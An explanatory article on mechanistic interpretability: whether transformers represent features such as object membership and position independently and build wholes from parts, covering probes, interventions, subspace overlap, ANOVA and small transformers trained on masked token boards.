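# Factorised representations and part-whole composition in transformers

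## What does it mean to factorise features and to build a whole from its parts?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or squares of an image), turns each one into a list of numbers, and revises those lists layer by layer until it can predict a token that is missing or comes next. The intermediate lists result from training rather than design, so researchers have to find out afterwards what the numbers stand for.

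Factorisation concerns whether a transformer represents independent properties separately, such as the colour and shape of an object in a picture. The network might store the colour in one place and the shape in another, or it might store "red star" as a single item with no connection to "red circle". Composition concerns whether the network represents a whole object using its representations of the parts. A network that recognises faces might first recognise the eyes, nose and mouth and use them to recognise the face, or it might go straight from the raw tokens to the face.

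### How a transformer edits its vectors

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the inside of a transformer as a running sum. The network starts by looking up each token's embedding, a learned vector that is the same wherever the token occurs, so "bank" starts from one vector in both "river bank" and "bank loan". Every layer then computes an update and adds it in. The running total for each token is the residual stream:

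residual stream after layer *n* = token embedding + update 1 + … + update *n*

An activation is the network's vector for one token at one stage of this process. After the last layer, a linear map turns the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

The updates come from multilayer perceptrons, which work on one token's vector at a time, and attention heads, which carry information between tokens. For each destination token, a head computes a weight for every token it can draw on. It multiplies each of those tokens' vectors by a matrix, averages the results using the weights, and multiplies the average by a second matrix before adding it to the destination's stream. The weights determine which tokens the information comes from, the matrices determine what information moves, and Elhage and colleagues stress that the two are separable. A head that adds information about "river"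 to the vector for "bank" is the kind of mechanism that gives "bank" different vectors in its two uses.

The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128. Different layers can therefore leave different information in different subspaces. A subspace is a set of vectors closed under addition and scaling, such as a plane through the origin in three-dimensional space. *Talking Heads*, a study of how the layers of language models communicate, found that GPT-2 has a three-dimensional subspace that indexes the positions of items in a list. When a prompt contains too many items, they crowd this subspace and the model has trouble copying the right one.

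A subspace need not line up with individual units of the network. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change what the model does. Someone who inspects the units one by one may therefore miss a feature that they could find by looking along a single well-chosen direction.

### Reading a feature, and showing that the network uses it

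A semantic feature is a property of the input that matters to the task. For example, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural is a semantic feature because the form of the verb depends on it. An abstraction, following *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Ferry, Ching and Kawai, 2023), is an internal representation shared by inputs that have the same semantic feature but otherwise differ. If the vectors for "dogs" and "senators" come to share a component for "plural", that component is an abstraction. The full vectors may still lie far apart, since dogs and senators have little else in common. Ferry and colleagues therefore looked for convergence both in whole vectors and in selected parts of them, where stronger differences cannot obscure it.

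Researchers usually look for such components with a linear probe, a linear classifier or regression trained to read a feature from activations. For example, they might record a model's activations for a few thousand nouns, fit a classifier to tell singular from plural, and test it on nouns that were not in the training data. According to the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019 and found many features in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length.

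A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it, so a probe at layer 20 can read a value that layer 3 used but no later layer will. The feature may also be a by-product of some other computation, or merely correlate with what the network tracks. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, showed that a probe can succeed on unused information by constructing a tiny network in which a probe recovers a sum perfectly although, by design, that sum plays no part in the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probes run a considerable risk of picking up spurious correlations because activations have so many dimensions. It recommends treating a probe's success as a hypothesis and testing it by other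 means.

The other main method is intervention, in which researchers edit the activations during a run to see whether the output changes as they predicted. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers. Researchers might suspect that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores the result at a certain location. To test this, they run the network on 4, 5 and 6, copy the activation at that location, and paste it into a run on 1, 2 and 3, which would normally give 6. If the location holds the sum of the first two numbers, and the rest of the network relies on it, the answer should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An answer of 15 would suggest that the location already held the total of all three. An answer of 6 would mean that the edit had no effect on the output.

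One such result proves little, so the hypothesis is established only if the prediction holds for every pair of inputs. But the method is a much stricter test of a representation than a probe is. According to Ferry and colleagues, a representation is causal if removing it damages the output. If replacing it with another one changes the output in just the way researchers would predict from its supposed meaning, they also see good reason to think it has been labelled correctly.

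### Seven values or twelve combinations

Take objects that come in three colours and four shapes. A joint representation gives every combination its own code, and there are 3 × 4 = 12 of them. A factorised representation encodes colour and shape each in its own subspace, in the same way whatever value the other takes, so it has only 3 + 4 = 7 values to store. In vectors:

factorised: activation(red star) = *colour*(red) + *shape*(star)

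joint: activation(red star) = *code*(red star)

In the factorised case, *colour*(red) is the same vector in a red star and a red circle. In the joint case, the codes for the two objects need not share anything. Factorising saves little here, but the saving grows quickly with the number of features. For ten features with ten values each, a factorised scheme has to represent only 100 values, whereas a joint scheme has to represent ten billion combinations. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) make a related comparison in *Representation Learning*. A system that assigns each input to one of *N* clusters needs on the order of *N* parameters. A system whose units can switch on in any combination can distinguish up to 2 to the power *N* cases with the same order of parameters. They attribute the gain to reuse, since each parameter serves many examples that are not near neighbours.

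A linear probe for colour can work perfectly well on a joint representation. If the twelve codes point in twelve independent directions, the probe can detect red by responding to the four codes that involve it. Being able to read both colour and shape is therefore no evidence of factorisation. Factorisation requires each feature to be represented in the same way whatever value the other takes, and this must be tested separately.

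For a transformer, the features are often less tangible than colour. Two examples are object membership (which object a token belongs to) and relative position (where the token sits in that object, such as the top left or the middle). Ferry and colleagues chose these features for their experiments on small transformers that filled in masked boards of tokens, because together they determine which token belongs in a gap.

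### A face from its parts

Composition concerns how a network forms its representation of a whole. In hierarchical construction, an early layer marks some tokens as belonging to an eye and others as belonging to a nose or a mouth. Attention in a later layer then combines those marks and writes "face" into the tokens' vectors. In flat construction, the layer that writes "face" works directly from information in individual tokens. A flat network may also mark eyes, even in an earlier layer than "face", but "face" does not depend on those marks.

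For that reason, neither the output nor the order of events can show whether a network builds the whole from its parts. The adding network answers 6 whether it computes 1 + 2 first or adds all three numbers at once. To find out, researchers have to disturb the representation of the eye while leaving the underlying token information intact, and check whether the representation of the face still forms.

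One reason to expect hierarchy is that it reduces the number of patterns a network has to recognise. Suppose that each of four parts of a face (two eyes, a nose and a mouth) can appear as any of five token patterns. That makes 625 possible faces at the level of tokens, but only 20 patterns to recognise if the network deals with the parts first. However, a flat network may not need to memorise all 625, because it may find a shortcut that works well enough on tokens, particularly if training puts little pressure on it to do better. Hierarchical construction is therefore plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether it happens.

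Whether a network factorises its features is a separate question from whether it builds wholes from parts. A network could keep object membership and position in separate subspaces and compute both directly from tokens, with no intermediate parts. It could also build faces in strict stages from parts whose codes combine part type and position, using one vector for "eye at upper left" and an unrelated vector for "eye at upper right".

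The two questions are connected by the reuse of parts. Suppose a later layer forms "face" when it finds the direction for "eye" in the right places. If an eye produces the same direction in every face, the layer can use one rule for all faces, including those that never occurred in training. Otherwise it needs a separate rule for each face, and recognising the eye first has no benefit. A part can therefore be reused in many wholes only if the component of its representation that the later layer reads stays the same across contexts. The rest of the vector can vary.

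### Where the questions come from

Both questions are older than the transformer. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks, on the grounds that thought is systematic. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had learned English by memorising a phrase book might know one sentence without the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the two thoughts must consist of the same parts, and that each part must contribute approximately the same meaning wherever it occurs. Idioms are an exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is not much help in understanding "kicked the bucket".

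Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that neural networks failed on both counts. In the networks they described, a unit labelled "A and B" could switch on a unit labelled "A", but it did not contain "A", because only its label had parts. Spreading the code over many units would not help, since a pattern across many units can still have no meaningful parts. They also considered features such as "John-agent" and "John-patient", which in present terms are joint representations of a person and a role. If those features are atomic, they replied, "John-agent" is no closer to "John-patient" than to "has-a-handle", and the link between the two thoughts about John and the girl is left unexplained. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, think language models are unlikely to use such a scheme because it also needs an independent vector for every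 pairing of a word with a position. With 50,000 words and ten positions, it would need 500,000 vectors, whereas separate codes for words and positions would need 50,010.

In *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, Smolensky (1990) showed how a single vector can represent a whole made of parts. He gave a vector to each filler (an element such as "dogs") and to each role (a position such as "object of the verb"), multiplied each filler by its role, and summed the results. As long as the structure does not exceed the network's capacity, one can recover every constituent from the sum. Without the roles, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. The paper showed what networks can represent, but left open what a network would learn if nobody built the scheme in.

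The two sides also disagreed about how much a part should stay the same from one whole to another. Smolensky expected a network's representation of "coffee" to differ between a can with coffee and a man with coffee. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that inference depends on parts keeping their meaning. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris only if "slower than" means the same thing each time. Both sides could be partly right about a trained transformer, because its vector for a word may keep a stable component and add others that depend on context.

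Machine learning researchers reached the same ideas by starting from data. In their review, Bengio and colleagues listed general assumptions about the world that might help a learning system. One was that several underlying factors generate the data, and that what a system learns about one factor mostly carries over to new configurations of the others. Another was that useful concepts form a hierarchy, with more abstract concepts defined in terms of less abstract ones. They called the recovery of the underlying factors "disentangling". *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gave a more precise definition, under which a representation disentangles a factor if a linear transformation can recover it, ideally one that depends on only a few elements of the representation. Disentangling differs from invariance. A representation of shape that is invariant to colour discards the colour, while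 a disentangled one keeps both and represents them separately.

In a transformer, "a few elements" has to become "a small subspace", because the residual stream has no preferred axes. The larger change is in the research question. Bengio and colleagues treated disentangled factors as a goal that better learning algorithms might reach, while Ferry and colleagues checked whether the factors were already present in transformers trained only to fill in missing tokens.

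## How can one test whether two features are represented independently?

Factorisation requires a stable code for each feature and separate subspaces for the codes. A network can have one without the other, so researchers use several tests, each of which can give misleading results.

A very small example is enough to compare the tests. Take two features, *a* and *b*, each equal to +1 or −1, and suppose that a network gives the four possible inputs one of these codes:

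without a product term: activation = (*a*, *b*)

with a product term: activation = (*a*, *b*, *ab*)

The code (*a*, *b*) puts the four inputs at the corners of a square. The code (*a*, *b*, *ab*) adds a third number, which is +1 when the features agree and −1 when they differ, so the inputs sit at the corners of a tetrahedron: (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). A linear probe for *a*, trained on all four inputs, can read off the first number in either code, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show which code is being used.

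### Training a probe with one value left out

In held-out-context probing, researchers train a probe for *a* on data that leaves out one value of *b*, then test it on that value. In the example, they would train at *b* = +1 and test at *b* = −1. Suppose they use a maximum-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the examples on either side.

With the code (*a*, *b*), the training vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, 1). They differ only in the first number, so the probe uses that number alone and works just as well at *b* = −1. With (*a*, *b*, *ab*), the training vectors are (1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1). The first and third numbers are equal in every training example, and the probe gives them equal weight, so its score is their sum. At *b* = −1 the vectors are (1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1). Both score zero, which is exactly on the probe's boundary, so accuracy falls to chance.

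Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, used this test on recordings from 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The correct response and the reward for each image depended on which of two contexts applied, and nothing on the screen marked a change of context. After an image appeared, a decoder could read the context from one part of the prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was at chance on conditions held out of its training data. Before the image appeared, accuracy on held-out conditions was lower in all three brain areas on trials where the monkeys went on to make a mistake, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not differ significantly.

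Bernardi and colleagues also ran the test on a case where they had good reason to expect a particular result. They trained a small neural network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. There are 35 ways to divide eight digits into two groups of four, and a linear decoder could recover all of them from the network's last hidden layer. Only the two groupings that the network was trained to report passed the held-out test.

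Both features have to pass the test, because a probe for one can generalise perfectly even when the other is not represented. If all the activations for *a* = +1 form one tight cluster and all those for *a* = −1 form another, a probe for *a* will generalise, but the activations no longer encode *b*. Ferry and colleagues tested both features on the masked boards. They trained a probe for object membership on all but one of the relative positions, tested it on the remaining position, and repeated this for every position. They then swapped the roles of the two features.

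Accuracy is also a coarse measure. Suppose the product term is slightly weaker, so that the code is (*a*, *b*, 0.9*ab*). At *b* = −1 the probe's scores are +0.19 and −0.19, both on the correct side, so accuracy is 100% even though a large product term remains. With 1.1*ab* the signs reverse and accuracy is zero. A score far below chance is therefore a sign of structure. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* reports a real example. A classifier trained to tell left from right using neural activity for a person's own position on a screen scored 0.73 on the position of prey the person had chosen and 0.32 on the position of prey the person had not chosen. The low score reflects a map with left and right inverted.

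Bernardi and colleagues' parallelism score is a finer measure, defined as the cosine between the direction that separates the values of *a* at *b* = +1 and the direction that separates them at *b* = −1. The score is 1 for (*a*, *b*) and 0 for (*a*, *b*, *ab*). It is only about 0.1 for (*a*, *b*, 0.9*ab*), even though that code passed the probe test fully. The representations in the monkeys' brains were also some way from perfectly factorised, even where the held-out scores were high. A linear decoder could separate more groupings of the eight conditions than a perfectly factorised code with the same held-out scores would allow.

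### Finding each feature's subspace

A probe shows where one can read a feature, but not necessarily where the feature moves the activations. To find the latter, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) used a vary-one analysis in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained small transformers on sequences generated by several hidden factors, so they could create inputs in which one factor varied while the others stayed fixed. For each fixed setting of the other factors, they subtracted the mean activation to remove those factors' contribution. They then pooled the results from many settings and applied principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The leading directions span a candidate subspace for the factor that varied.

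A feature with only two values should need one dimension. In the code (*a*, *b*), varying *a* moves the activation along one line. In (*a*, *b*, *ab*), it moves the activation along (1, 0, 1) when *b* = +1 and along (1, 0, −1) when *b* = −1, and these two directions span a plane. The extra dimension is a sign that the features may not be represented independently. Shai and colleagues also recommend this check, because a factor that takes up more dimensions than it needs may not have a fully factorised code.

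The method requires data in which one factor can vary alone. Where factors depend on one another, Shai and colleagues instead fit a regression from activations to the factors and take the subspace spanned by its weights. This subspace is not quite the same as the one spanned by the activation's movements when a factor varies. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and activation movements scale in opposite ways. If every activation doubles along one axis, movements along that axis also double, but a probe's weight there must halve to give the same output. A comparison between a subspace of weights and a subspace of movements therefore depends on the scale chosen.

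Once each factor has a subspace, one can compare dimensions. Add up the dimensions of the separate subspaces, then pool all the data and count the dimensions they span together. For two subspaces *A* and *B*, the two figures differ by the dimension of whatever *A* and *B* have in common:

dim(*A*) + dim(*B*) − dim(*A* + *B*) = dim(*A* ∩ *B*)

In the representation (*a*, *b*), each feature spans one dimension and the pooled data span two, so the features share no dimensions. In (*a*, *b*, *ab*), each feature spans a plane, but the pooled data span only three dimensions. The two planes therefore share one dimension (2 + 2 − 3 = 1), which is the axis of the product term *ab*.

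If the dimensions add up, the subspaces share no direction and are therefore linearly independent, but they may not be orthogonal. For example, two lines through the origin 10 degrees apart span two dimensions, just as they would at 90 degrees. Shai and colleagues mistakenly treat zero intersection and orthogonality as equivalent in their methods appendix, so their claim of orthogonality has to rest on a separate measure of overlap.

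That measure uses principal angles. The smallest angle between any direction in *A* and any direction in *B* is the first principal angle. The next is the smallest that remains among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on until the smaller subspace runs out of dimensions. The overlap is the average squared cosine of these angles:

overlap(*A*, *B*) = Tr(*P*<sub>A</sub> *P*<sub>B</sub>) / *d*<sub>min</sub>

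Here *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> are the matrices that project a vector perpendicularly onto each subspace, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and *d*<sub>min</sub> is the dimension of the smaller subspace. An overlap of 0 means the subspaces are orthogonal, and an overlap of 1 means one contains the other. For the lines 10 degrees apart, the overlap is cos²(10°), or about 0.97.

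Real activations are noisy and spread a little into every dimension, so Shai and colleagues count only as many dimensions as they need to explain 95% of the variance. The test can still miss overlap with this threshold. If two features have the same variance and lie along lines 10 degrees apart, 99% of the pooled variance lies along the line midway between them. The pooled data then count as one dimension instead of two, which reveals the overlap. But at 30 degrees the pooled data need two dimensions, which matches the sum of the features' separate counts even though the overlap is still 0.75.

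A low overlap also needs a baseline, because even random subspaces overlap little in a high-dimensional space. Shai and colleagues' main models had 120-dimensional activations, and two random planes in a space of that size have an expected overlap below 0.02. They used untrained networks as their baseline, and the subspaces of different factors overlapped substantially in those networks. A drop in overlap during training is therefore better evidence of independent representation than a low overlap alone.

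### Separating main effects from interactions

Functional ANOVA, short for analysis of variance, measures the product term directly. It splits each activation into an overall mean, a main effect for each feature, and an interaction term:

activation(*a*, *b*) = *μ* + *h*<sub>a</sub> + *h*<sub>b</sub> + *h*<sub>ab</sub>

- *μ* is the mean over all inputs.
- *h*<sub>a</sub> is the mean over all inputs with that value of *a*, minus *μ*. The definition of *h*<sub>b</sub> is analogous.
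- *h*<sub>ab</sub> is whatever remains.

The split is exact. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, applied it to prompts containing three months, varying each month independently. Three features give three main effects, three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction. The researchers measured the size of each term as its average squared length divided by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean. Subtracting the mean matters because the mean accounted for most of the growth in activations from layer to layer in the models they studied.

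In the code (*a*, *b*, *ab*), the main effects are (*a*, 0, 0) and (0, *b*, 0), and the interaction is (0, 0, *ab*). All three have the same average squared length, so the interaction accounts for one third of the variance. In (*a*, *b*, 0.9*ab*), it accounts for 29%, but the held-out probe detected none of it.

Two features can have no interaction and still share a subspace. Suppose a network stores features *a* and *b*, each either −1 or +1, as the single number *a* + 2*b*. Their contributions add, so the interaction is zero. But as the stored number goes through its possible values of −3, −1, 1 and 3, *a* alternates between −1 and +1, so no linear probe can recover it. If the inputs are balanced, with every combination of values equally common, the dot products between the terms of an ANOVA average to zero over all the inputs. The terms are orthogonal in this sense because of how ANOVA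 defines them, whatever the angle between the features' subspaces.

The table compares five codes, using exact dimensions and the subspaces from a vary-one analysis.

| Code | Best ordinary probe for *a* | Probe for *a* trained at *b* = +1, tested at *b* = −1 | Dimensions, summed / pooled | Overlap | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*a*, *b*) | 100% | 100% | 2 / 2 | 0 | 0 |
| (*a*, *b*, 0.9*ab*) | 100% | 100% | 4 / 3 | 0.5 | 29% |
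| (*a*, *b*, *ab*) | 100% | 50% | 4 / 3 | 0.5 | 33% |
| *a* and *b* on lines 10° apart | 100% | 50% | 2 / 2 | 0.97 | 0 |
| *a* + 2*b* on one line | 75% | 50% | 2 / 1 | 1 | 0 |

The fourth row shows that a held-out probe can fail even when the code for *a* is identical at both values of *b*. The probe was trained only at *b* = +1, so training did not penalize sensitivity to *b*, and changing *b* to −1 moves one test point across the probe's boundary. This failure is a particular risk with binary features. If *b* has ten values and nine are in the training data, the probe may find a direction that *b* does not affect.

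An interaction between two features is not necessarily a defect. A network that has to name the token at a given position in a given object must combine the two features at some stage, and will usually have an interaction term by its last layer. The features only need to be separate at the layer where the network uses them separately. An interaction can also be large and orderly without influencing the output, and Arora and colleagues found some in the calendar prompts that they could remove with little effect on the answer.

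### Swapping one feature between two runs

To test for independence by intervention, researchers take activations *h* and *h′* from two runs and replace the part of *h* that lies in the subspace for *a*:

edited *h* = *h* − *P*<sub>A</sub>*h* + *P*<sub>A</sub>*h′*

The output should then change as if *a* had taken its value from the other run, while *b* had kept its own.

Copying the first number from a run with *a* = +1 and *b* = −1 into a run with *a* = −1 and *b* = +1 gives (1, 1) in the code (*a*, *b*), which is what the network produces for *a* = +1 and *b* = +1. In the code (*a*, *b*, *ab*), it gives (1, 1, −1), which no input produces. If later layers get *a* from the first number, the swap still succeeds. If they get it by multiplying the second number by the third, they still get *a* = −1 and the swap has no effect. Tests based on activations alone can't distinguish a network that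 reads *a* the first way from one that reads it the second way, though only the former treats *a* as a separate feature.

To test independence by swapping one feature between two runs, the runs must differ in both features. Ferry and colleagues used two boards with the same layout but different objects, masked the same position on each, and swapped the part of the activation that coded for the object. If the network then fills the masked position with the other object's token, object membership has changed as predicted. But because the position was the same in both runs, the test couldn't detect whether the swap had carried position across too. A more stringent version of their experiment took the replacement from an average over many tokens of the other object, which removes the identity of any single token. If those tokens come from every position in the object, averaging also removes information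 about any particular position.

A swap can succeed simply because it replaces so much of the activation that other features are transferred too. To control for this, Ferry and colleagues compared swapping the units that mattered most to a probe for object membership with swapping random sets of the same size. They also swapped units chosen for how well they encoded the token's identity, to check that token identity had not produced the effect.

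A swap can also fail even when the two features are represented independently. When Ferry and colleagues edited one token at an early layer, later attention layers could restore the original value from the object's intact tokens. Editing all the object's tokens at once strengthened the effect at those layers, so the weak single-token result had understated how much the network used the representation. A swap can also fail because the subspaces are not orthogonal. If the lines for *a* and *b* are 10 degrees apart, the component along *a*'s line includes 98% of *b*'s contribution, so the swap changes both. Adding the main effect *h*<sub>a</sub> for the new value and subtracting *h*<sub>a</sub> for the old one avoids this because it does not involve a projection.

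### Is orthogonality meaningful?

Features on lines 10 degrees apart are still separable. A later layer can read *a* along a direction perpendicular to *b*'s line, where *b* has no effect. But only 17% of *a*'s signal lies in that direction, so noise distorts the reading far more than it would if the lines were perpendicular. Orthogonality is therefore a practical advantage, at least if the angle is a property of the network and not of how someone chose to describe it.

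The angle between two vectors depends on the inner product, a rule for multiplying vectors that determines which are perpendicular. The usual choice is the Euclidean dot product. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that training does not single out this choice at the output of a language model. The model gives each context *x* a vector *λ*(*x*) and each word *y* a vector *γ*(*y*), and the probability of the word is proportional to exp(*λ*(*x*) · *γ*(*y*)). Applying any invertible matrix *M* to the word vectors and its inverse transpose to the context vectors leaves every dot product, and therefore every prediction, unchanged. But it can change the angle between two word vectors, and because the training objective depends only on the predictions, it does not determine that angle.

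Park and colleagues proposed choosing the inner product based on what the concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Changing English to French and changing English to Russian are not, because the same word cannot undergo both changes. A causal inner product makes the directions for every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

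To estimate it, they assumed that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This led them to a formula based on Cov(*γ*), the covariance matrix of the word vectors:

⟨*u*, *v*⟩ = *u*ᵀ Cov(*γ*)<sup>−1</sup> *v*

The formula rescales the space so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction (whitening), then measures ordinary angles. In a space of *d* dimensions, causal separability leaves *d* numbers in the formula undetermined. Park and colleagues set them to the simplest values because they had no principle for choosing them.

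One test used LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and 27 concepts, such as male to female, lower case to upper case, and French to Spanish. For 26 of these, word pairs that differed in the concept shared a common direction. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product, and many of the exceptions involved related concepts, such as different properties of verbs.

This is weaker evidence of separation than it may seem. Any set of linearly independent directions is orthogonal under some inner product, so the existence of one for 27 concepts in a space of thousands of dimensions would prove little. Park and colleagues estimated their inner product from the whole vocabulary rather than from the 27 directions, so their result is not true just by definition. But Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*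 that the same orthogonality appears practically everywhere, including where it should not. Whitening can produce it, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway.

Park and colleagues' intervention is more convincing because it measures changes in the model's predictions, which do not depend on the choice of inner product. They used the inner product to convert a concept's direction among the word vectors into one they could add to the model's representation of a context. For contexts such as "Long live the", adding the male-to-female direction raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not change the probability of "King" relative to "king". Adding the capitalisation direction did the reverse.

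All of this concerns the model's output, and Park and colleagues left the intermediate layers to future work. In those layers, the answer depends on which part of the model one examines. An attention head computes its weights by multiplying query vectors by key vectors, and Yao and colleagues show that one can again distort one set and compensate in the other without changing what the model computes. They conclude that the angle between two keys is not a property of the model's computation, and that anyone generalising from it must show that it recurs across training runs.

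The residual stream is more constrained. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to Track Your Tangent Space* that its zero point and Euclidean geometry are not arbitrary. Layers add their updates to the stream, and many models apply RMSNorm before a layer reads it, which divides each vector by a measure of its Euclidean length. Stretching the stream along one axis would change those lengths and, in general, the model's behaviour. Rotating the stream would change neither, and it would also preserve every angle. Euclidean overlap is therefore reasonable to measure in the residual stream of a model that uses RMSNorm.

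Some results do not require this argument. According to Yao and colleagues, any invertible linear change of coordinates preserves the exact dimension of a subspace and of the intersection of two subspaces. It also preserves whether an interaction term is zero. But it can change principal angles, the number of dimensions needed for 95% of the variance, and the accuracy of a maximum-margin probe on a held-out value. For example, the codes with 0.9*ab*, *ab* and 1.1*ab* differ only in the scale of one axis, but the probe scores 100%, 50% and 0% on them.

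## What did small transformers trained on masked boards do with independent features?

In an early study from December 2023, Ferry and colleagues looked for both factorisation and part-whole composition in the same trained transformers. They wrote the rules that generated the data, so they knew which features a network could usefully represent and could look for each one.

### The boards and the network

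The data are square boards with 8 or 10 tokens a side. One of ten background tokens fills the board, and one or more objects are placed on top at random. Each of the ten objects is a fixed 3 × 3 arrangement of tokens, which the researchers chose at random from ten object tokens. Some boards also contain larger objects made of four of the 3 × 3 objects. An "unknown" token replaces some of the tokens on the board, and the network has to predict the original tokens.

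Because the choices were random, the same token can occur in several objects, and more than once in a single object. On average, each object token occurs in about six of the ten objects, so one visible token is weak evidence of which object it belongs to. Suppose token 14 is at the centre of object A and token 17 is at the centre of object B. To fill in a masked 14 at the centre of A, the network has to infer from the surrounding tokens both that the object is A and that the gap is at its centre. Together these facts determine the token, but either one alone usually leaves several candidates.

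The network has three blocks, each with a two-headed attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each token's activation has 64 dimensions, and every token can attend to the whole board. Each square has its own 32-dimensional position vector, which the network attaches to the activation before every attention layer and every MLP. The layers can use this vector but can't change it. Many transformers instead add a position vector to the token embedding at the start, so the two share the residual stream. The researchers kept position separate so that the residual stream would not have to carry it, which makes the stream easier to interpret and edit.

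A network of this size was large enough for the task. In the median training run, it restored every masked token on all the test boards with one object and on 91% of those with two.

### What the tokens of one object come to share

Some features need no computation. A background token is always background, and the embeddings of the ten background tokens resembled one another before any layer had acted on them. The same token occurs in different objects, so its embedding can't encode which object it belongs to, and the network has to compute that from context.

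To find out where this happens, Ferry and colleagues recorded activations at four points in each block: the attention layer's update, the MLP's input, the MLP's update, and the block's output. They compared two kinds of pairs of visible tokens. Pairs of the same token in different objects started with identical vectors, while pairs of different tokens in the same object started with different ones. In the attention updates, these similarities reversed, as vectors for the same token in different objects moved apart and vectors for different tokens in the same object converged. By the output of the last block, the vectors clustered by token again, as the prediction requires.

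This comparison used only the ten units that carried the most information about membership. This selection favours grouping by object, so the comparison exaggerates how much of the activation changes. But the convergence does not depend on the selection, because tokens of the same object also had similar vectors across all 64 dimensions at some stages, most clearly in the attention updates. A linear probe could decode membership almost perfectly from the first attention update onward, including at stages where the vectors converged much less.

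Masked tokens give a cleaner test, since they all start with the same "unknown" embedding. Anything their activations encode about the object must have come from other tokens through attention. A probe trained on visible tokens transferred to masked tokens increasingly well with depth, and perfectly at the attention updates with the strongest convergence. The network therefore uses the same code for membership in visible and masked tokens.

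The code also covers variants of an object. The researchers trained another network on objects in which some cells could hold alternative tokens, much as a face may have its eyes open or closed. A probe trained on one variant of each object recognised the other variant perfectly at the attention updates of the second and third blocks. The variants shared their other tokens, so this test is easier than transfer between entirely different arrangements. Membership codes formed even in networks whose training boards contained no larger objects, so a recurring pattern of tokens is enough to produce them.

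### Swapping one object for another

The researchers swapped object membership between two boards by exchanging units just before the last MLP. Exchanging the 10 to 20 most relevant units was enough to make the network output the other object's token. When the units were chosen at random, about 40 of the 64 had to be exchanged. A random set of 40 contains, on average, 12 or 13 of any given 20 units, so the random swaps may have worked because they included enough of the most relevant ones.

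Individual units may not correspond to the feature, so Ferry and colleagues also constructed new axes. They trained a classifier to tell the tokens of object A from those of object B and took its weight vector as the first axis. They then removed that direction from the data, trained another classifier on what was left, and repeated this until they had a full set of axes. When a swap could change the answer, exchanging the component along a single axis was often enough to give the other object's token a probability of at least one half. With the original units, they had to exchange 18 on average. But the single axis separates only one pair of objects, and telling ten objects apart may require up to nine dimensions.

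Swapping membership had its strongest effect in the last attention update and at the input to the MLP that follows. Swapping token identity had little effect there, but a large one after that MLP. This suggests that the last attention layer supplies the object and the last MLP turns object and position into a token.

Membership also influences the computation at earlier stages, although later attention layers could repair edits to a single token there. Editing all the object's tokens together had a stronger effect than editing one at those stages, but the same effect where no attention layer followed. This pattern is consistent with attention repairing the single-token edits.

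The effect fell only slightly when the replacement came from a prototype, the average activation over many tokens of object B. This control also bears on factorisation, although the researchers did not use it that way. An average over all of an object's cells does not single out any one cell, yet the network still predicted the token that B has in the masked cell. No attention layer comes after the last MLP's input, and board position alone does not reveal the cell, because objects can be anywhere on the board. The MLP must therefore have obtained the cell from what the edit left intact in the token's own activation. This is what one would expect if the network can change the object while keeping the cell.

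An edited activation may be unlike anything the network produces by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proved that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such activations unless the natural ones fill a box aligned with the axes. If they fill a disc of radius 1, for example, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. An unnatural activation is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can be misleading if it activates a pathway that is normally idle.

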